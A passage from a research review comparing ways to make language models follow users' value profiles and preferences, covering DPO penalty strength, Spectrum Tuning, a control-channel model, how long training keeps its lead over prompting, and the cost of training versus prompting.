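The strength of the penalty affects steerability, though not in every test. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at several penalty strengths (β). With β = 2, the model's default moved almost completely to the trained side, but steerability stayed above 80%. With β = 0.05, the default moved just as far and steerability fell below 25%. A developer could therefore keep the penalty strong and get nearly the same default while losing much less steerability.

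RLHF on Llama 3.1 gave the same result in multiple choice and nearly the opposite in free text. Free-text steerability fell during training, but it ended lower with a strong penalty (4.31 at β = 0.1) than with a very weak one (5.38 at β = 0.001), which the formula doesn't predict. Many of these models had also stopped assigning much probability to the answer letters or sentences, so the RLHF runs are harder to interpret than the others.

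Disagreement among the people who supply the preferences protects minority views less than one might expect. In one set of runs, the researchers reversed the preferred answer for a random quarter of the questions. The reward models sided with the majority on at least 83% of new questions. With the weakest penalty, the assistant then chose the majority's side by default 93% of the time, almost the same as the 92% when the labels were unanimous. When the researchers reversed 45% of the labels, the figure was 70%, well above the majority's 55% share. Pooled preference training can please many people, as it did in PRISM-X, and still underrepresent the views of the rest.

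Dierking and colleagues also propose adding a second penalty to the training objective. The developer chooses how often each view should appear by default, and the penalty grows as the model departs from those proportions. In two trial runs, the mix of views moved closer to the target, and reward training on a different dimension still worked. The penalty addresses the default mix, and the researchers don't claim that it protects steerability.

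They also say that their main experiment does not describe deployed models, whose training combines many goals and values. The experiment instead trained models on a few hundred questions that all favour the same side. Each setting was run only once. After recognition training, seven of the twelve Llama models put less than 20% of their probability on the two answer letters, so their scores compare two unlikely outputs. The other five kept at least half of their probability on the letters and were just as steerable, at 95% on average, which makes the recovery more believable.

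*AntiPaSTO* (2026) measured steerability at successive stages of a real assistant's training, though it steered through the model's internal signals instead of prompts. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish each stage, DPO lowered the steerability of both the instruction-following and reasoning versions. The reasoning version then recovered after reinforcement learning and had the highest score of all. The effects were small (the best score was 6.4, apparently out of 100), so they mainly suggest that later training doesn't always reduce steerability.

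### Spectrum Tuning

The better evidence on real assistants comes from *Spectrum Tuning*. Sorensen and colleagues compared the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned versions released by the same developers. Each model received a task description and some examples, such as one person's answers to several survey questions, and had to predict the next answer. The researchers tried three prompt formats for the instruction-tuned models and kept the best.

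Of 76 comparisons, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7; the paper's counts omit one. Two of the seven gains were on predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what assistant training optimises. Instruction tuning rarely reduced performance on eight ordinary tests of ability, so the tuned models could still learn from examples. They had more trouble when the examples described a person whose answers differed from what the models would otherwise predict.

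Spectrum Tuning is the researchers' remedy. It starts from the pretrained model and works as follows:

1. Choose a task, for example one person's survey answers, with a short description.
2. Shuffle the examples and place them one after another behind the description. One time in five, leave the description out.
3. Have the model predict each answer from the description and all the examples before it. Train only on the answers, using the same −log probability as in SFT, and skip the first answer if there is no description to predict it from.
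4. Go through the data only once.

For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything such a person might plausibly say. As more answers arrive, it does best by narrowing that range to fit this person. Ordinary SFT usually shows one good answer per request, so it doesn't train the model to do either. Training on the data only once also limits memorisation, which would make the model too sure of particular answers.

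The researchers tested the result on tasks from sources they had kept out of training. The table shows the average across the five multiple-choice tasks, weighted equally. Loss is the average −log probability of the person's actual answer, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy: pretrained | Accuracy: instruction-tuned | Accuracy: Spectrum-tuned | Loss: pretrained | Loss: instruction-tuned | Loss: Spectrum-tuned |
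|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.0% | 42.7% | 43.0% | 1.53 | 5.08 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 45.4% | 44.1% | 46.7% | 1.56 | 4.41 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 41.1% | 40.8% | 1.64 | 1.69 | 1.31 |

On accuracy, Spectrum Tuning mostly matched the pretrained model, with ten ties, three significant gains and two losses. It beat the instruction-tuned models by less than one point on average, but by 2.2 to 3.7 points on the World Values Survey task, the closest of the five tasks to a value profile. On predicting chat preferences, the instruction-tuned Gemma scored 44.6% and the Spectrum-tuned Gemma 38.6%. The instruction-tuned Llama was also slightly more accurate than its Spectrum-tuned counterpart, but the Spectrum-tuned Qwen scored 51.4%, compared with 46.3% for the instruction-tuned Qwen.

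The results look very different when measured by loss. For Gemma and Qwen, the instruction-tuned models' loss is more than three times that of the Spectrum-tuned models. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, while loss also depends on the probabilities it assigns. Suppose a person answers "agree" to 60% of a certain kind of question and "disagree" to the rest. One model gives "agree" a probability of 60%, and another gives it 99%. Both predict "agree" every time, so both are right 60% of the time. But the first has an average loss of 0.67 and the second 1.85, because the second model's loss is very high whenever the person answers "disagree".

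The instruction-tuned models behave much like the second one. On the World Values Survey task, the instruction-tuned Gemma's confidence was off by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with less than one point after Spectrum Tuning. The instruction-tuned Llama was off by only 2.4 points, which fits its much lower loss. We would also expect this overconfidence from the formula for reward training, since a weak penalty drives probabilities toward 0 and 1.

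Which measure matters depends on the product. An assistant that writes one answer for one person depends mainly on what it ranks first, and dedicated training did little to improve that. A system needs accurate probabilities if it simulates a population, has to offer variety, or should ask the user when it isn't sure. When Sorensen and colleagues asked for 100 answers to tasks with many valid ones, the instruction-tuned Gemma gave about 6 different valid answers and the Spectrum-tuned Gemma gave about 40.

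It may be possible to fix overconfidence without training. Dividing all of a model's token scores by a constant greater than 1 makes its probabilities less extreme. An experimenter could choose the constant on separate data and see how much of the difference in loss disappears. Since this wouldn't change the ranking of the answers, any remaining advantage in accuracy would have to come from better use of the examples.

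In one control experiment, the researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models instead of the pretrained ones. This is the cleanest comparison for someone deciding whether to train an existing assistant. Accuracy rose by less than two percentage points, or about 4% in relative terms, and the multiple-choice loss fell by more than half.

In the other, they used the same format to train on questions with a single correct answer, which don't require steering the model toward anyone. With equal amounts of data, these models came within about 1% of those trained on the Spectrum data in both accuracy and loss. The Spectrum data made a clear difference to variety and to matching the spread of people's answers, but most of the gain in predicting one person's answers seems to have come from learning the format.

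The test also differs from following a value profile because the model usually has to predict a choice, and much of the information about each person comes from examples of past answers, in a prompt limited to 1,024 tokens. A model could get slightly worse at this and still write well for someone who asks for short answers and no comments.

### A control channel from the start

Both Spectrum Tuning and recognition training try to repair a model after its pretraining. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, build the steering in from the beginning. They argue that ordinary pretraining creates the problem, because a model has to guess from the preceding text what kind of text comes next. If a model has learned from Wikipedia and Reddit, its prediction for the next token is in effect

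p(next token | text) = p(next token | text, Wikipedia) · p(Wikipedia | text) + p(next token | text, Reddit) · p(Reddit | text)

Anyone who writes a few sentences in the style of Reddit can change the probability the model assigns to each possible source of the text, and so change its behaviour. An instruction in the prompt is only more text, which the model weighs along with the rest. If the model instead receives the source, such as "Wikipedia", as a separate input, it no longer has to infer the source from the text.

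The researchers replaced these two labels with 844 features, each described in words. They found the features by running the training text through another model and using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal signals into more interpretable parts. For each passage of about 256 tokens, they gave their own model some of the features that were present and some that were absent. A separate part of the network processes these features and passes them to the part that generates text. Nothing passes in the other direction, so the text can't directly overwrite the features. The researchers also joined passages from different documents at 15% of the boundaries, so that the preceding text was less useful for predicting what came next and the model had to rely on the features.

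The result is Mancelle-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. As it writes, it predicts the features of its next passage, and the user steers it by blending in the features they want. The test used 100 concepts that were not in the model's steering training, with ten everyday instructions for each. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared, how well the answer followed the instruction and how fluent it was. Without steering, the concept score was about 0.3 for all the models.

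| Model | How it receives the concept | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Control channel, set from 144 example texts | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B | Control channel, set from a one-sentence description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| Pythia 2.8B, with assistant training | Prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
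| The same Pythia, also trained to follow concepts in prompts | Prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |

Castillo and colleagues report that their model, Mancelle, steers more strongly than comparable prompted models while staying fluent. This holds against prompted Pythia, an older model. Against Qwen and SmolLM3, Mancelle's lead of about 0.1 is within the margin of error, and its answers are much less fluent. Its best result also uses example texts for each concept, half with the concept and half without, while the prompts only name the concept. When the channel gets a description instead of examples, Mancelle scores slightly below both Qwen and SmolLM3.

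Qwen and SmolLM3 had more than 20 times as much pretraining as Mancelle and far more assistant training, which probably accounts for much of the difference in fluency. The researchers also trained two models of about 400 million parameters on the same data, one with the channel and one without. The model with the channel steered better than the other did with any method applied to it, so the channel itself does seem to help. Steering through the channel was also harder to undo with opposing text in the prompt than steering by prompt alone.

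The last two rows of the table are the most informative for someone choosing between training and prompting. Pythia barely responded to the concept in its prompt until the researchers trained it on about 361,000 conversations in which the prompt named a concept and the answer reflected it. Its concept score then rose from 0.45 to 1.61, the highest in the study, with a modest loss of fluency. This is the simplest form of dedicated steerability training, and it needed no new architecture. The researchers note that the comparison favours this model over Mancelle, because its test prompts came from the same template as its training prompts.

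Better general training might have achieved most of that gain. Qwen and SmolLM3 scored about 1.2 when prompted, without any of this special training. They differ from Pythia in many other ways, so we can't say exactly how much their assistant training contributed, but their scores show that good general training can produce a model of this size that responds well to a prompt. Nobody gave Qwen the special training, so the remaining difference of 0.4 could be a lasting advantage or just the benefit of practising with the test's template.

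The concepts have little to do with anyone's values. One is "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures", and an answer scores well if it brings that subject into a reply about something else. People who rated 150 of the answers gave the same concept score as the judge 60% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. The judge's ratings are therefore about as good as human ones, but they measure how well a model can insert a theme, whereas a user who values tradition wants advice that takes tradition into account.

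### From small models to frontier systems

These results come mostly from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The only commercial model is GPT-4.1 mini, which was never OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI has not disclosed its size. Sorensen and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

The formula for reward training doesn't depend on model size, so training a frontier model on pooled preferences also pushes it to turn a slight majority into a fixed default, and its developer may well train it for longer. If the model keeps that default when a request includes a profile, it will lose steerability too.

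The content of the training probably matters more. The severe losses that Dierking and colleagues found came from data that always treated one side as right and included no requests for the other. Large developers train on many system messages that specify different behaviour, which rewards a model for switching. The released assistants in *Spectrum Tuning* had been trained with complete recipes of this general kind, and their accuracy on individual people's survey answers was only 0.5 to 2.2 points below that of the pretrained models. Llama, the smallest of the three, was by far the least overconfident, so the developer's recipe seems to matter more than the number of parameters, at least in this range.

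Frontier models' behaviour is consistent with a mild version of the problem. They usually shift in the prompted direction, which a model that had collapsed as badly as the one-sided Llama could not do. But they have trouble shifting by the right amount or far from their defaults. The same narrowing could cause this, and so could deliberate caution or the difficulty of the task. Outsiders can't tell which without the pretrained versions of these models.

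Developers can test whether a frontier model becomes less steerable during training, because they keep copies of it from each stage. They could give the same value profiles to the copies from before and after preference training, ask for both sides of each question, and score written answers as well as multiple choice. The earliest copies would need worked examples in the prompt to respond sensibly, so every copy should get the same ones. If steerability falls between two stages, developers could give the later copy a short round of recognition training to see whether the loss is as easy to reverse as it was in Llama 3.1. Outside researchers could run a similar test on the largest open models whose pretrained weights are public.

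## Whether the gain lasts and what it costs

General models improve every few months, so a team that trains its own model to follow value profiles has to ask how long the training will be worth having. The answer depends on which of two quantities it measures. The gain is how far the trained model beats its own starting model when both get the same profile. The lead is how far it beats the best model that the team could prompt instead. The two are related by

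lead = gain − gap

where the gap is how far the best promptable model beats the starting model when both have the profile. The gain can stay the same for years while the lead disappears, because each new general model can widen the gap.

Janus had already lost its lead when Lee and colleagues published it. The table uses Mistral 7B Instruct as the baseline for Janus's gain. Janus was actually trained from the pretrained Mistral 7B, but that model scored only 2.23, so measuring from it would make the gain look far too large.

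| Best model available for prompting | Its score | Gap | Janus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 3.93 | 0 | +0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 | 0.17 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4.39 | 0.46 | −0.22 |

Using more computing power on each answer did not restore the lead. Lee and colleagues trained a separate scoring model on their profile data, had Janus+DPO write 64 answers to each item, and kept the highest-scoring one. This raised the result from 4.24 to 4.31, still below that of Llama 3 70B Instruct.

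### Why the gain might fade or persist

Developers of general models can add the same kind of training to their next release, so the prompted assistant would have it too. Stronger models may also get more out of a profile without this training, because they are better at working out which line of it matters for a question. In either case, a fixed training method should add less to each new generation of assistants. If strength alone is enough, the method should also add less to larger models than to smaller ones within a generation.

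The gain might last because ordinary assistant training can narrow the range of a model's answers, and every new assistant goes through that training. If each one needs the same correction, training on value profiles should add about as much to the next assistant as it did to the last. Lee and colleagues found some support for this narrowing when they compared models' answers to opinion and personality questions with those of people in the US and Japan. Ordinary assistant training had reduced Mistral's similarity to people about twice as much as Janus's training had.

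Preference data may also contain information that is missing from the prompt. For example, someone may reliably pick one kind of answer without being able to describe it. If so, the gain from training should persist at every model size but shrink when the prompt includes a better description or more examples of the person's choices.

### One recipe on two generations of Llama

The most direct test is to repeat one recipe on successive generations of models. Lee and colleagues did a small version of this by training Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on the Janus data. They report these models' scores separately for the five benchmarks that supplied the test items, so the table uses simple averages, which differ slightly from the overall scores above.

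| Generation | Small models, trained on profiles | Small model, prompted | 70B model, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.19 (7B), 4.32 (13B) | not tested | 3.86 |
| Llama 3 | 4.34 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.45 |

In the Llama 2 generation, a trained 7B model beat a prompted 70B model by a third of a point. In the next generation, the trained small model scored about 0.1 below the prompted 70B model. The trained models had improved by 0.15 between generations, and the prompted 70B models by 0.59.

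The gain over each model's ordinary instruction-tuned version shrank much less than the lead did. By the same averages, the recipe added 0.20 to Mistral and 0.17 to Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 has no such figure because the researchers didn't test its small instruction-tuned versions.

This is what we would expect if the gain persists but the lead over prompting fades, though the evidence is thin. It covers only two generations of models, both long out of date, and the judge had also written the training answers. Absorption may explain part of the prompted models' improvement, since Meta has described training the Llama 3 family on varied system messages, but Llama 3 was also better than Llama 2 at almost everything else. Repeating the experiment with the same data on each major open model released since 2024, and comparing each with its prompted version, would be cheap and much more informative.

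### Does a larger model gain less?

In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same reinforcement learning method to train models of three sizes to work out what the user really wanted, write that down, and then answer. Each test item contains a question, such as whether to quit a job, and a few sentences about the user's situation. A model judge scored each answer against a list of points that mattered to that user. The table shows scores out of 100 for the instruction-tuned versions.

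| Starting model | Best result from prompting | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.2 | 45.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.6 | 57.9 | 3.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 6.5 |

The largest model gained the most from training, so there is no sign that the benefit shrinks as models get larger. However, the three models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. The untrained Gemma beat the trained Qwen by almost ten points, so prompting Gemma is the better choice for anyone who can use either. The same judge supplied the training reward and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

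Results on smaller models are similar. For *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) built a dataset around 50 famous people, with 100 pairs of answers per person for training and 100 for testing. They used GPT-4 to label which answer each person would prefer, and human annotators agreed with the labels 78% of the time. They trained a single model on many people, with information about the person before each question, and tested it on people left out of the training data. They measured how often the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other one, so guessing would score 50%.

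| Model | Prompted with two examples of the person's choices | Same examples, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 58% |
| Zephyr 7B | 49% | 59% |
| Ministral 8B | 49% | 56% |

The untrained models did no better than guessing. Training added 7 to 10 points, and the gain showed no trend with model size. The untrained models' scores appear to come from only ten of the 50 people, so these gains are approximate. Training's advantage was less certain when the models wrote answers. When both prompts included the same GPT-4-written description, GPT-4 preferred the trained Zephyr's answer to the untrained one's on 58% of about 100 questions, with a margin of error of about ten points.

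Tang and colleagues also tested whether preference data contains information that a description can't convey. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten people, using only that person's choices. Without descriptions, these personal adapters beat the shared model on the people they were trained for. When the prompt contained a good description, the shared model did as well or better, so in this dataset a good description could replace personal training. But GPT-4 had both chosen the preferred answers and written the descriptions, so the preferences were ones that GPT-4 could put into words. Real people's choices may be harder to describe.

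A third study, *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026), includes a much smaller model and a comparison with a current frontier model. It covers decision models, which choose from a list of options instead of writing an answer. It raises the same question of when training improves on a prompt, though it doesn't study steerability. Li and Wagle trained Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3.5 4B on public datasets with human labels, including many examples of sorting customer requests by purpose. In one of their tests, Banking77, a model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories.

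| Model | Banking77 | Average of other public tests | JevBench, a mixed set of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, prompted | 22.2% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained | 60.5% | 59.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, prompted | 69.0% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, trained | 75.2% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 86.0% | 91.5% | 94.4% |

Li and Wagle conclude that training helps the small model broadly and the larger one mainly in targeted areas. The accuracy figures support only part of this conclusion. Both models improved mostly at sorting requests, which they had been trained on, and the small model's accuracy on the other tests rose by little more than a point. Its calibration improved more generally. On JevBench, the average gap between its stated probabilities and its accuracy fell from 28 to 12 percentage points.

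The Banking77 results fit the fading argument better than the studies of personalisation do. Training removed about half of the errors made by the 0.6B Qwen model and a fifth of those made by the 4B model. The prompted 4B model also beat the trained 0.6B model, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat both trained models by more than ten points on the task they were trained for. However, the two Qwen models come from different generations, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of newer general training.

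The untrained 4B model also improved without any change to its weights. When Li and Wagle let it reason for up to 4,096 tokens before choosing, its JevBench score rose from 81.4% to 94.8%, level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without such reasoning, their best trained version, which used LoRA, scored 84.0%. A team whose prompted model performs poorly should try adding reasoning before collecting training data.

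These studies give no good reason to expect the gain from personalisation training to vanish in models of up to 24 billion parameters. CoSAlign's supervised fine-tuning also improved GPT-4o by roughly as much as it improved an 8B model. But a model from a better family often outperforms a personalised one without this training.

### Remembering a preference in a long conversation

A trained model might keep an advantage in long conversations, where a prompted one may lose track of the profile. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep following a user's preferences as a conversation goes on. Their benchmark, PrefEval, has 1,000 preferences, each expressed in three ways, and matching questions on 20 everyday topics. For example, a user says early on that they don't like jazz, talks about other things, and then asks what to do in New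 Orleans. After ten unrelated exchanges, most models followed users' preferences less than 10% of the time.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 80% of the topics and tested it on the rest. To create the example answers, they had Mistral respond right after seeing the preference and a reminder to consider it. They then removed the reminder, inserted 0, 5 or 10 unrelated exchanges between the preference and the question, and trained the model to give the same answers.

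On the new topics, the trained model beat every tested method of prompting Mistral, including one that searched the conversation for relevant passages and put them in the prompt. The version trained on conversations with ten unrelated exchanges still worked well in longer conversations with 70, and much better than the versions trained with fewer than ten.

So the model could already follow a preference when reminded, and training made it do so without a reminder. Developers should be able to build this kind of gain into their models easily, because it needs neither a stronger teacher model nor human-written answers. Some stronger models of the time could also follow preferences when reminded. The table shows how often they followed users' preferences about restaurants when the users were travelling.

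| Model | 10 exchanges, no reminder | 10 exchanges, reminder | 300 exchanges, no reminder | 300 exchanges, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

With a one-sentence reminder, o1-preview was almost perfect even after 300 exchanges, or about 103,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair because o1-preview reasons before answering, which takes more computing. With the other two models, a reminder worked well in a short conversation but failed completely in a long one. All three models are old, so these failures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but anyone testing a prompted arm in long conversations should include a reminder.

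### When training pays for itself

Suppose that the trained and prompted arms give equally good answers, so that only cost matters. Training pays for itself over a given period once the number of queries exceeds

N = (F + kR) / (p − t)

Here F is the cost of the first round of training, R is the cost of repeating it each time the team changes models, and k is the number of changes. One query costs p for the prompted arm and t for the trained arm.

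The computing cost of F can be very small. Tang and colleagues needed less than 12 GPU-hours per model, or under $36 at an assumed $3 an hour. Data, staff time and testing cost far more, and testing is necessary because training can make a model worse. When Li and Wagle trained their 4B model only on sorting requests, it answered "yes" too often, and its JevBench score fell from 81.4% to 74.9%.

A team can move a prompt to a new model in minutes, though it has to test the prompt again. Adapters and other trained weights work only with the model they were trained for, so the team has to repeat the training. Building the steering into pretraining, as Castillo and colleagues do, makes changing models even more expensive.

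As an example, we assume that the first round costs $20,000, each repeat costs $5,000, and the model changes twice a year. The first year then costs $30,000 and the second $10,000. We also assume that each query uses 1,500 tokens. For the trained model, we use Li and Wagle's estimate of $0.046 per million tokens for a 4B model, and we assume $1 per million for the larger prompted model.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost keeps falling steadily at that rate, its average over a year will be (1 − 1/13) / ln 13, or 36% of the starting cost.

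| What the training replaces | Saving per million queries | Training cost to recover | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 581-token description, on the same 4B model | $26 | $30,000 | 1.1 billion |
| The larger model, at constant prices | $1,431 | $30,000 | 21 million |
| The larger model, with both prices falling 13-fold over the year | $515 | $30,000 | 58 million |
| The same in the second year | $40 | $10,000 | 250 million |

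The first row uses the length of the longer descriptions in PRISM-X, whose personalised model replaced them with ten vectors. Using fewer prompt tokens saves almost no money on a cheap model. A model trained to follow written profiles doesn't even use fewer tokens, because its prompt still has to include the profile.

Replacing a larger model is a better reason to train. At constant prices, the team needs about 57,000 queries a day to break even in the first year. If the larger model cost $10 per million tokens instead of $1, it would need only about 5,500. Falling prices weaken the case for training because they reduce the saving on each query but not the cost of staff and data. If the team kept paying $0.046 for its trained model while the price of equally good prompting fell 13-fold a year, prompting would become cheaper after about 14 months.

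The assumed costs matter more than the exact results, so a team should substitute its own. Epoch AI's estimate of falling prices is based on benchmark scores, and the cost of steering well may fall more slowly. Buyers also get the lower prices only if they switch to cheaper models as they appear. Li and Wagle's $0.046 is for choosing between options, which requires almost no output. Written answers will cost more because output tokens are usually more expensive than input tokens. Training can also make answers longer. The models that Amirizaniani and colleagues trained write out their reasoning and up to 400 tokens about the user's intent before they answer.

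### Cases that favour training

The trained model's lead over prompting depends on which models a team can use. A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company, or an app that must work offline, may be limited to small models on its own hardware. A prompted frontier model is then not an option, and if the trained model starts from the best small model available, its whole gain from training counts as a lead.

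But privacy doesn't always require training. *CoSteer* (2025) keeps the user's information on their device, where a small model uses it to adjust the output of a large model in the cloud. Across five pairs of models, the combination generally matched users' preferences better than either the large model without the information or the small model with it.

As the calculation shows, high volume favours training, especially when the task is narrow and rarely changes. A bank that sorts millions of messages into the same 77 categories can spread the cost of training over all of them. But GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 points more accurate than the trained 4B model, so the bank would still have to decide whether the cheaper model's extra mistakes would cost more than it saves.

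Plenty of preference data also helps, especially when the preferences are hard to describe. The amount needed varies by person. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the adapter for Halle Berry beat the untrained model after fewer than 20 pairs of answers, while the one for Donald Trump needed about 60. Few people will compare 60 pairs of answers to set up an assistant, so personal training is most practical for services that already record their users' choices.
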